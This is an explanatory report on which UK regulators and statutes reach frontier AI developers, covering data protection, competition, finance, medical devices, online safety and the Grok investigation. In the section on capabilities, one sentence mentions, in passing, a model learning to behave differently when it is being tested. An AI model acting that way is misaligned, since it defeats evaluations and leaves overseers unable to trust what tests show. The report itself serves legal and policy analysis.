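# Frontier AI developers outside UK regulators' remits

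## How the UK divides responsibility for regulating AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. The United Kingdom has no general statute on artificial intelligence and no AI regulator. Instead, regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or licensing medicines, apply existing law to AI in their own fields. This arrangement is usually called sector-led regulation.

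Dividing responsibility by sector suits companies that use AI for a definite purpose. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants already answers to a financial regulator, and the model is a new way of doing something the regulator already oversaw. A company that trains a general-purpose model does not belong to any such sector. This is the basis for the claim that frontier developers fall outside any regulator's remit, though that phrase conflates several different statements about the law.

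### One model, from developer to applicant

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to its consultation on the subject, works through a fictional case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a ready-made recruitment tool from a UK software company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms. Quantum Talent built it on a foundation model (a model trained on very large amounts of data that can be adapted to many tasks) from a company outside the UK, which had trained the model on biased historic employment data. Ms Smith, a clearly suitable candidate, is not shortlisted. She gets no satisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and files a discrimination claim, and an investigation finds that the tool discriminates.

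The overseas company chose the training data, tests and safeguards, and decided whether and in what form to release the model. Quantum Talent could adapt the model, check its shortlists for bias and hold the product back if they were skewed, but it had no say in the original training. Count Your Pennies decided whether to use the tool and whether a person would review the rejections, while Ms Smith had no control over any of these decisions.

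The law commonly places liability on the last company in the supply chain, here the accountancy firm, and only in limited circumstances on the supplier immediately above it. Under equality law it can be difficult to hold anyone but the final user of the tool liable, though Quantum Talent might be liable if it had an agency relationship with its customer or had agreed by contract to comply with equality law. A negligence claim can reach companies further up the chain if they breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. The data protection regulator could also act against Count Your Pennies for processing Ms Smith's data unfairly. Some laws apply only to companies based in the UK, which makes the maker of the model harder to act against.

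Count Your Pennies is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI model in its own product, service or decisions. The UK government defined "developer" more broadly, to include anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, so Quantum Talent is a developer too. Officials kept a separate label for the small group that builds and pre-trains the most capable foundation models, and "frontier AI developer" refers to this group. A developer that offers its own model to the public as a chatbot is also a deployer, so rules about consumer services may apply to it even if they don't cover how it trained the model.

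### The 2023 white paper

The present arrangement dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative administration published a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Its authors proposed to regulate the use of AI and not the technology. A chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothing shop, they reasoned, should not face the same regulation as a similar program in medical diagnosis. They set out five principles for regulators to apply:

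- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and organisations should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
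- Accountability and governance: someone should answer for the supply and use of a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

None of the five principles has the force of law. The UK government asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers and resources they already had, and created no new rights or routes to redress. It rejected a cross-sector AI regulator, saying one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the expert regulators' work. Ministers kept some central functions for their own departments, including monitoring risks across the economy and looking for gaps between regulators.

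They also expected to introduce, when parliamentary time allowed, a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. That duty would have bound regulators, not companies, and a regulator could have met it and still decided that its sector needed no action. Ministers left the principles without statutory force in 2024. In September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the UK still had no comprehensive AI legislation, and the dedicated AI bill many had expected had not appeared.

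In the white paper, the UK government accepted that legal responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate a risk. It did not reassign any responsibility, however, because it considered the question too complex and fast-moving to settle. It was concerned that wrongly placing liability on businesses that only use AI could discourage them from adopting it, and that holding foundation model developers responsible for too much of what third parties do with their models would hamper innovation.

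Officials acknowledged that a defect in a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, could quickly affect every product adapted from it. They said these models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", but still thought it premature to regulate them specifically. The word "single" is important because a model that falls partly under five regulators may be badly covered but is not outside all five remits. Later versions of the claim often omit this distinction.

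### What a remit is

A regulator's remit is the persons, activities and harms over which Parliament has given it powers. These powers normally come from an Act of Parliament or regulations made under one. The legislation sets out who owes a duty and what they must do or avoid, and it gives the regulator specific powers, such as to demand documents, impose fines or order a product off the market. If a regulator exceeds its powers, a court can overturn its decision.

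The legislation usually applies to people according to their role. Data protection law, as the UK government pointed out, distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, who handle it on their behalf. Product safety law uses the roles of producer and distributor. Neither regime has a role for developers of general-purpose models, so each covers a developer only when something it does puts it in one of the existing roles, such as controller.

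In February 2024 the UK government asked fourteen bodies, from the schools inspectorate to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their approach to AI. Six of them come up most often in arguments about frontier developers:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law against organisations that handle personal data.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer protection law.
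- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises and supervises firms that provide financial services.
- Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecommunications and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, certain online services, including social media and search engines.
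- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines and regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device.

*Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls some of this law "horizontal" because it applies across the economy, as data protection and equality law do, and other law "vertical" because it applies to one domain, such as medical devices. An insurer that sets its premiums with an algorithm may have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law together. Four of the regulators (the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom) coordinate through the voluntary Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which gives them no extra legal powers.

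UK regulators differ in their powers as well as in the subjects they cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that many regulators would be unable to force AI users and developers to comply with all five principles. Some regulators had told the UK government that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider applying them.

The white paper uses self-driving cars as its example of a regulatory gap. Road safety in Britain depended on licensing drivers, and a car driven by software has no human driver to license. The UK government concluded that regulators could not solve this alone, and ministers took an Automated Vehicles Bill to Parliament. Officials thought regulation would become even less coherent if regulators instead filled gaps by reading their remits more broadly than Parliament may have intended.

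### Before release and after harm

Rules also differ in when they take effect. The strictest kind is prior approval, where a company may not release a product until an authority permits it. The manufacturer of a new medicine, for example, submits its evidence and generally cannot market the drug until the MHRA grants a licence.

Parliament can set requirements that companies must meet before selling a product, without making them get permission to sell it. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, for example, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled smart speaker may not offer it to UK customers unless the speaker meets minimum security requirements. No official has to examine the speaker first, but the manufacturer faces enforcement if it does not comply.

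Ms Smith's discrimination claim is an example of enforcement after harm. The Equality Act already prohibited the discrimination, but she could not bring a claim until the tool had rejected her. The prospect of such claims does influence companies beforehand, but less so when only the deployer is liable because, as the UK government acknowledged, organisations that use these systems may not be well placed to identify or reduce the risks. The accountancy firm, for example, can stop using the tool but cannot fix the underlying model.

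Enforcement after harm also depends on somebody being able to withdraw the product. MPs heard evidence that nobody can reliably recall some models once copies are widely distributed, according to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Society for Computers & Law's account of a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended in 2023 that ministers explore giving regulators powers that apply to developers before harm occurs.

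### Three claims in one phrase

People who describe frontier developers as "outside any regulator's remit" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

*No regulator supervises frontier developers as a class.* In finance, a firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation to carry on regulated business, and the FCA then supervises the firm itself. No UK body authorises and supervises companies that train AI models in this way. The UK government decided against creating one in its white paper, and conceded a year later that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. The Commons committee has since called for a new statutory regulator for AI safety, as the Society for Computers & Law reported.

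*No binding duty covers the safety of training, internal deployment or release.* A binding duty is a legal obligation whose breach a regulator or court can sanction, so a company's published promise does not count. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. At that stage there may be no customer and no product on the market, so consumer and product law may barely apply. The same committee listed ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, including insufficient controls on training, testing and internal deployment, and the lack of mandatory safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use. Data protection law can apply to training, but a developer could comply with it fully and still produce a model that helps an attacker write malicious software.

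*No authority can demand access to a model or stop its release.* The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* said in September 2026 that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks. Developers deal voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Both committees were arguing for new legislation, so their accounts of existing law are worth checking against the statutes, especially where regulators already have powers to demand information. Power over a product is also narrower than power over a model. The MHRA can require a manufacturer to remove an unsafe medical device from the market, but if that device ran on a general-purpose model, the developer could still supply the model to everyone else.

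Parliament could change any one of these positions without changing the others. In 2023, the UK government floated one such change, a legal duty on developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This duty would not have given anyone the authority to halt a release.

A fourth and much stronger reading is that no law applies to frontier developers at all. This does not follow from the other three, since a company with no supervisor of its own can still break competition law. The UK government did not accept it either. Officials wrote in 2024 that some regulators can already enforce existing law against developers of the most capable systems, and cited the CMA's view that competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as deployers. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* records that the ICO told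 the committee AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". However, the government also admitted that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that train these models. Testing the fourth reading therefore requires checking whom each Act binds, for what conduct, and whether it applies to a company that did the training abroad.

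## Laws that bind a model developer directly

Data protection law can apply to a model months before it has any customers. The main statute is the UK GDPR, Britain's post-Brexit version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It covers the processing, including collecting, copying and storing, of personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. A developer that copies much of the public web to train a language model will pick up people's names, their medical histories from support forums and their convictions from local newspapers. The developer is a controller of this data because it decided to collect it and what to do with it. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the regulator's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, starting with model training (Joint Committee on Human Rights,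 *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

### Duties before training

A controller needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Developers that scrape the web can't realistically ask everyone whose data they collect for consent, so they rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a genuine purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. In December 2024, after a consultation on generative AI, the ICO concluded that this was the only basis open to developers that train on scraped personal data. It said they must still show that scraping is necessary, since some publishers license data that they collected openly. Health information, political opinions and other sensitive data need a further legal condition, and developers that scrape the web collect such data even when they aren't looking for it.

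The developer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment is a written account of what the company will do with the data, why it needs to, how this could harm people and what the company will do to protect them.

If the assessment leaves a high risk that the developer cannot reduce, the developer must consult the ICO before starting. The ICO then has eight weeks to give advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases. However, the developer writes the assessment and judges the remaining risk itself, so it does not have to consult the ICO if it considers its safeguards adequate. Nor does it routinely have to file or publish the assessment. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether the regulators before her could refuse prior approval for a new AI product, Malcolm replied that the ICO had "no veto as such".

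The ICO can still get a developer to change its plans by asking. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. It resumed the plan that September with a simpler way for users to object. The ICO said that it had not approved the processing and that Meta remained responsible for showing it was lawful.

### What the ICO can demand

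When the ICO suspects a breach, it can order a company to hand over information and inspect its premises and systems. It can issue an enforcement notice that requires the company to change or stop its processing. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a training run uses personal data unlawfully, the power to order a stop to processing comes close to a power to halt the run.

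The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will give the ICO new powers to require a technical report from a third party at the provider's expense and to compel witnesses to answer its questions. Malcolm said the reports would let his staff look "under the hood" at how developers construct models and test them for bias. On 4 February 2026 he said both powers were still on their way. The Act also requires the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, but the ICO was waiting for regulations from the science and technology department.

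These powers are a partial exception to the claim that no UK authority can examine a frontier developer's internal work. A report under the 2025 Act could presumably cover how a company selected its training data, what it filtered out and how it tested the model. But the ICO's questions would have to be about data protection. It could ask whether a model reveals people's addresses or treats ethnic groups unfairly, but it would have no basis for commissioning a report on whether the model helps people make nerve agents.

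### Erasure and data minimisation

People have a right, in certain circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. A company can do this in a customer database by deleting the person's row, but a trained model has no such row. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, by small amounts in response to text, so the effect of one person's data is spread across many weights and mixed with the effects of everyone else's. Deleting a web page from the stored training data does not change a model the developer has already trained.

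Retraining the model without the page would be the thorough solution, but a developer can hardly do that for every request. Malcolm acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that blocks, safeguards and filters might give effect to the right instead. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating a woman's address helps her only on services that run it. If the developer has published the weights, other people can run the model without the filter.

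Data minimisation means that a controller may use only as much personal data as its purpose requires. A payroll department can list the details it needs to pay people, but the makers of a general-purpose model can't write such a list, because they don't know what people will use the model for and more data has generally produced more capable models. Malcolm pointed out that minimising data also sometimes increases bias. For example, a developer that removed every mention of ethnicity could find it harder to check whether its model treated ethnic groups differently.

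He saw these mostly as questions of how to apply the existing principles, which regulators could work through with companies, though he accepted that ministers might have to look at some of the tensions. That seems reasonable for bias but less convincing for erasure, because a filter leaves in place what the person asked the company to remove.

### Capabilities without personal data

Even if those questions were fully answered, most of the risks from frontier models would remain outside data protection law. The law governs what a developer does with the authors' names on scientific papers in a training set, but not what the model learns from those papers about growing a virus. It also doesn't govern a model learning to behave differently when it is being tested. A dangerous capability isn't a data protection matter if the developer could remove all personal data from the training set and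 still produce it.

The law can arguably be read more widely. Impact assessments have to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include more than privacy. If a developer trains on personal data and the resulting model endangers lives, the processing arguably helped to create the danger. But the connection is weak, since the personal data may have contributed nothing to the harmful capability, and a company could challenge the ICO in a tribunal for relying on this argument. Malcolm, who did not make this argument, told the committee that the ICO's remit was "very much about the protection of data" and that the government and others were considering open questions about foundation models.

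### Competition and consumer law

The CMA began reviewing foundation models in May 2023 and published principles for the market that September. The principles include continuing access to data and computing power for developers, and information for customers about the risks and limits of models. They are not binding, so the CMA can enforce them only where they overlap with competition, merger or consumer law. In April 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia), and warned that powerful companies could use these links to shut out competition.

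The CMA reviewed Amazon's investment in Anthropic in 2024 and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in a review that ended in March 2025. It decided that neither deal qualified for investigation under the merger rules, so it did not examine their effects on competition. Anthropic's UK business was too small, and in the CMA's view Microsoft influenced OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the CMA to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The company must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then set rules for the company's conduct in that activity and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

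In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation covered the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results but not, at that stage, its Gemini assistant. To designate a company for its general-purpose models, the CMA would need to show that the company has entrenched power in supplying them, which is difficult while several developers keep overtaking one another.

The 2024 Act also lets the CMA require a company to carry out a specified demonstration or test when it needs information for its work on digital markets. On paper, a UK authority can already make a large developer test its own system and hand over the results. The purpose of the test limits this power too. Rules for designated companies must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Trust and transparency might cover how a company explains its model's limitations to users, but it's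 hard to see how the CMA could use that aim to hold back a model that is good at cyberattacks.

Consumer law applies to developers of any size that deal with UK consumers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken the main consumer protection rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions must not mislead people about what they are buying. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that people pay for must also be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described.

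A developer that falsely advertises that independent doctors checked its chatbot's medical advice has probably broken the law if the claim would influence an average customer's decision to subscribe. These rules would be much harder to apply to a false statement about biological weapons testing in a technical document that few customers read.

Competition law can hinder safety. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrict competition, which could include a promise among rival developers to delay their next models. The Act exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction, but the developers would have to show that theirs qualified.

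### Models that generate child sexual abuse material

Parliament has also legislated against some image-generating tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates offences aimed at generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. Both apply to companies as well as individuals, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Online Safety* (2026). UK law has treated realistic computer-made images of child abuse much like photographs since 1994, when Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" to the Protection of Children Act 1978, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* recounts. But offenders were taking off-the-shelf models, training them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Home Office acknowledged in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) that these adapted models were not themselves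 illegal.

To fill that gap, the 2026 Act creates an offence of making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or of possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights and an online image generator could both count. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who consents to it or connives in it is also guilty.

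How far this offence binds a frontier developer depends on the model's purpose. A general image model may produce abuse images if its safeguards fail, but its developer did not make it for that use. The Home Office states in its factsheet that "this offence will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the target as offenders who optimise models to produce the material. A court would apply the Act, not the factsheet, but the two seem to lead to the same result for an ordinary developer.

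Companies that host models that others have adapted are more exposed. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was supplying. An internet service that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and promptly removed it or blocked access once it found out. Neither protection would cover a company that knew about an abuse model on its site and left it there.

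The offence does not require developers to test their models or build in safeguards. Until now the criminal law has made such testing harder, because a tester who produced an abuse image would have committed a crime. The UK government described this problem in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* in November 2025, when it announced a legal route for testing. Under the 2026 Act, the Secretary of State can permit suitable organisations to possess these image generators for purposes such as testing what they can do, but developers can still choose not to test their models.

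The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but most of it needs regulations to bring it into force. The law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that a first group of provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August the official text still marked the offence on child sexual abuse image generators, in sections 72 to 74, as "prospective", meaning it was not in force. Further regulations made on 2 September set 26 October as the start date for the anti-social behaviour reforms in sections 1 to 6, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026).

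### When UK law applies to developers abroad

Many frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and can train their models anywhere with enough computing power. Whether UK law applies to them depends on the statute. The UK GDPR covers processing of personal data in the context of a company's UK establishment, even if the computers are elsewhere. It also covers a company with no UK establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK or to monitoring their behaviour there.

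An American developer with British subscribers will normally have to comply with UK data protection law when it handles those subscribers' data. It is less certain whether the law covers training, because the developer may have copied millions of British people's web pages in California a year before it offered them a service, and it could argue that the copying did not relate to that service.

The litigation over Clearview AI is the best guide so far to the meaning of "related to". Clearview, a US company, scraped photographs of faces from the web and social media into a database that its customers could search to identify people. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that the regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice.

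Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal found that Clearview's work was within the regulation's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* by the barristers' chambers 11KBW. Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and national security bodies and their contractors, and the tribunal considered the activities of foreign states to be beyond the regulation.

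The ICO won its appeal in October 2025. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the law also applies to a company that does no monitoring itself if its processing is related to monitoring by someone else. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the law covered Clearview because it collected data for its clients to use in their monitoring.

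That ruling is not final either. On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), published by the law firm Ashfords in March 2026, discussed what that appeal might mean. By then, nearly four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal had also sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the rules.

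If the ruling stands, the ICO will be better placed to argue that a developer's scraping relates to what it or its customers do later. Against a frontier developer, though, the ICO would more naturally rely on the service offered to UK users, because most people who use a chatbot aren't monitoring anyone, whereas Clearview built a tool for identifying people. Enforcement may also be easier against a frontier developer than against Clearview, because a company with a London office and millions of British customers has more to lose from ignoring a fine.

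Whether competition and consumer law apply also depends on a company's effect on UK markets and its dealings with UK consumers, not on where it trained the model. The new offence on child sexual abuse image generators has a narrower reach. It covers conduct abroad by companies incorporated in the UK, so the British subsidiary of an American developer could commit it overseas in circumstances where the parent could not.

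Copyright depends much more on where the copying happens. Owners enforce their rights by suing, and no regulator is responsible for copyright. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK and abandoned that part of its claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

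Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, so Stability was liable for bringing the model into the country (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the photographs is not an infringing copy of them.

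The judge did not decide whether the training was lawful. In a later ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, published by The National Archives, she had the court's order record that Getty pursued its other claims up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. Developers therefore can't cite the case as permission to train on copyright works in Britain, though they can see the advantage of training elsewhere.

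The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). The law firm HLC listed the appeal as still pending in July 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trained its model abroad could infringe UK copyright by bringing the model into the UK, and the owners of the photographs could sue.

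## Laws that stop at a sector or a use

Data protection law can apply when a developer trains a model on personal data. Whether financial services, medical device and online safety laws apply depends on what a company does with the finished model. A developer can sell the same model to a bank, a hospital supplier and a games studio with little change to its own legal position, although the bank and the hospital supplier answer to regulators for how they use it.

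### Banks and the companies that supply them

The financial activities that need authorisation include taking deposits, lending to consumers and advising people on investments. A bank must follow the rules of both the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

A developer doesn't take deposits or lend, so it needs no authorisation to sell a model to a bank. It might need authorisation if its own chatbot recommended particular investments to customers. Otherwise the duties stay with the bank, which must vet its suppliers, manage the risks they bring and plan for their failure.

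Supervising banks one at a time does not deal well with the risk from a supplier they all share. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned in 2021 about growing reliance on a few cloud companies. Parliament responded in 2023 by letting the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The Treasury may do so only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activity depends on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them.

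HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA recommend a supplier, though the Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier and invites its views, usually allowing three months. It must also consult the three regulators.
3. The Treasury weighs the evidence against the legal test and generally decides within another three months.
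4. It tells the supplier which of its services it considers material, then makes regulations that name the company. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves them.
5. The regulators oversee those services. They can gather information, investigate, and make and enforce rules for the supplier.

The rules for designated suppliers include scenario testing, incident reports to regulators and affected firms, self-assessments, and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. These legal duties fall directly on technology companies that are not financial firms, which makes the regime the closest thing in UK financial law to supervision of an AI developer.

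The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, and the Treasury has not designated any company for its work as an AI developer.

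Some of the nine are closely connected to frontier AI, however. Google Cloud belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind, and banks often reach other developers' models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. If the Treasury counted access to a model among a cloud company's material services, the regulators could oversee how reliably the company supplied it. The July announcement named the companies but did not list their material services.

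The Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. The committee welcomed the July list but said ministers might need to add specific AI firms as the sector's use of AI grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). A developer would be a more obvious candidate if, say, most large banks ran their fraud checks on its model.

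Even then, the regulators would not supervise the developer as they supervise a bank. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Resilience rules suit a model outage that leaves banks unable to process payments. They are less suited to a model that stays online but makes the same mistake about borrowers at every bank, and even less to a model's ability to help someone plan a cyberattack on a power station.

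### Medical devices and intended purpose

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The labelling, instructions and promotional material show what the manufacturer intends. Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical software, and only the one that offers it for diagnosis would be selling a medical device.

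Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to read chest X-rays and sells it to hospitals to flag possible tumours. That company is the manufacturer of a medical device. It must compile technical evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed, and register the device with the MHRA. If the device is in a higher risk class, an independent approved body must also assess that evidence. Once hospitals are using the device, the manufacturer must monitor it and report serious incidents.

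The general-purpose model inside a product that reads X-rays is not itself a medical device, because its developer offers it for writing, coding and many other tasks. The product's manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it bought, so it must check that the model is good enough for reading X-rays. The regulations don't require the model's developer to check this.

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends more on how its developer markets it than on how people use it. Millions of people could describe their symptoms to a general chatbot without turning it into a medical device. But a developer that advertised its chatbot as a way to diagnose skin cancer could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service that the chatbot gives no medical advice. The developer would then be the manufacturer of that product, though not of every other product that runs on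 the same model.

The dividing line causes problems when the developer changes the model. An update could make the model better at coding but slightly worse at reading X-rays. The device manufacturer would then have to check whether its safety evidence still held, even though it had changed nothing itself. The manufacturer can reduce this risk with a contract that keeps an older version available, but the developer may eventually want to retire that version.

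### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to certain types of service. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, lists user-to-user services, where people can post or share material that others see, and search services. The Act covers these only if they have links with the UK, which a foreign company can have. It also covers services that publish pornography, which must check that visitors are adults.

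User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for illegal activity, and they must protect children from material such as encouragement to self-harm. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from the company or block access to its service.

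A chatbot that replies to posts on a social network operates on a user-to-user service, and a chatbot that searches the live web can count as a search service. But a companion app where each person talks privately to a model, with no web search and no pornography, can fall outside the Online Safety Act. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom's powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level". He said some chatbots and image generators were at the edge of Ofcom's remit or outside it.

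### The investigation into X over Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI. People can use it through its account on the social network X or as a separate service. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using the Grok account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children.

Ofcom could investigate X because X is a user-to-user service. It used its formal powers to examine how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily people could report it and how X's moderators dealt with the reports. Breeze said Ofcom was also looking at whether X had properly considered people's privacy.

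Ofcom had not reached a decision in the investigation by 14 October 2026, the date of its update *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. Officials were about to decide, on the evidence they had gathered, whether X had met its duties. If they have reasonable grounds to believe it has not, they must send X a provisional view and let it respond before making a final decision.

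The investigation had already led X to change its service, after Ofcom found that users who had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography there. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content and to complaints and reporting.

Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. After Ofcom contacted SpaceXAI, the company blocked people from using that service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making pornographic images, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

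These concessions show that a regulator can influence a developer without formal powers, at least during a public scandal. But they may be less reliable than legal duties, because the company could relax restrictions that no law required. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* also reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

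Ofcom's powers over X also do not extend to Grok's training. If it finds a breach, it can require X to assess risks properly or remove illegal images faster. X could perhaps comply by removing the Grok account from its network, but the same model would still be available elsewhere.

### Powers to bring in more chatbots

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in evidence in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that involved neither contact between users nor live search (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thought the Act already covered much of the risk from chatbots, and described the remaining gaps as "a theoretical possibility". A month earlier, however, such a gap had left Ofcom unable to investigate the standalone Grok service.

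Narayan said that ministers were seeking a permissive power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring in chatbots the Act did not cover. Such a power allows ministers to extend the law but does not oblige them to. The Bill became law in April 2026, but this did not bring every chatbot under Ofcom, because the law would be extended only if ministers used the power. They had apparently not brought in all the remaining chatbots by mid-October, when Ofcom said it would keep talking to SpaceXAI about how the Act applied to the separate Grok service.

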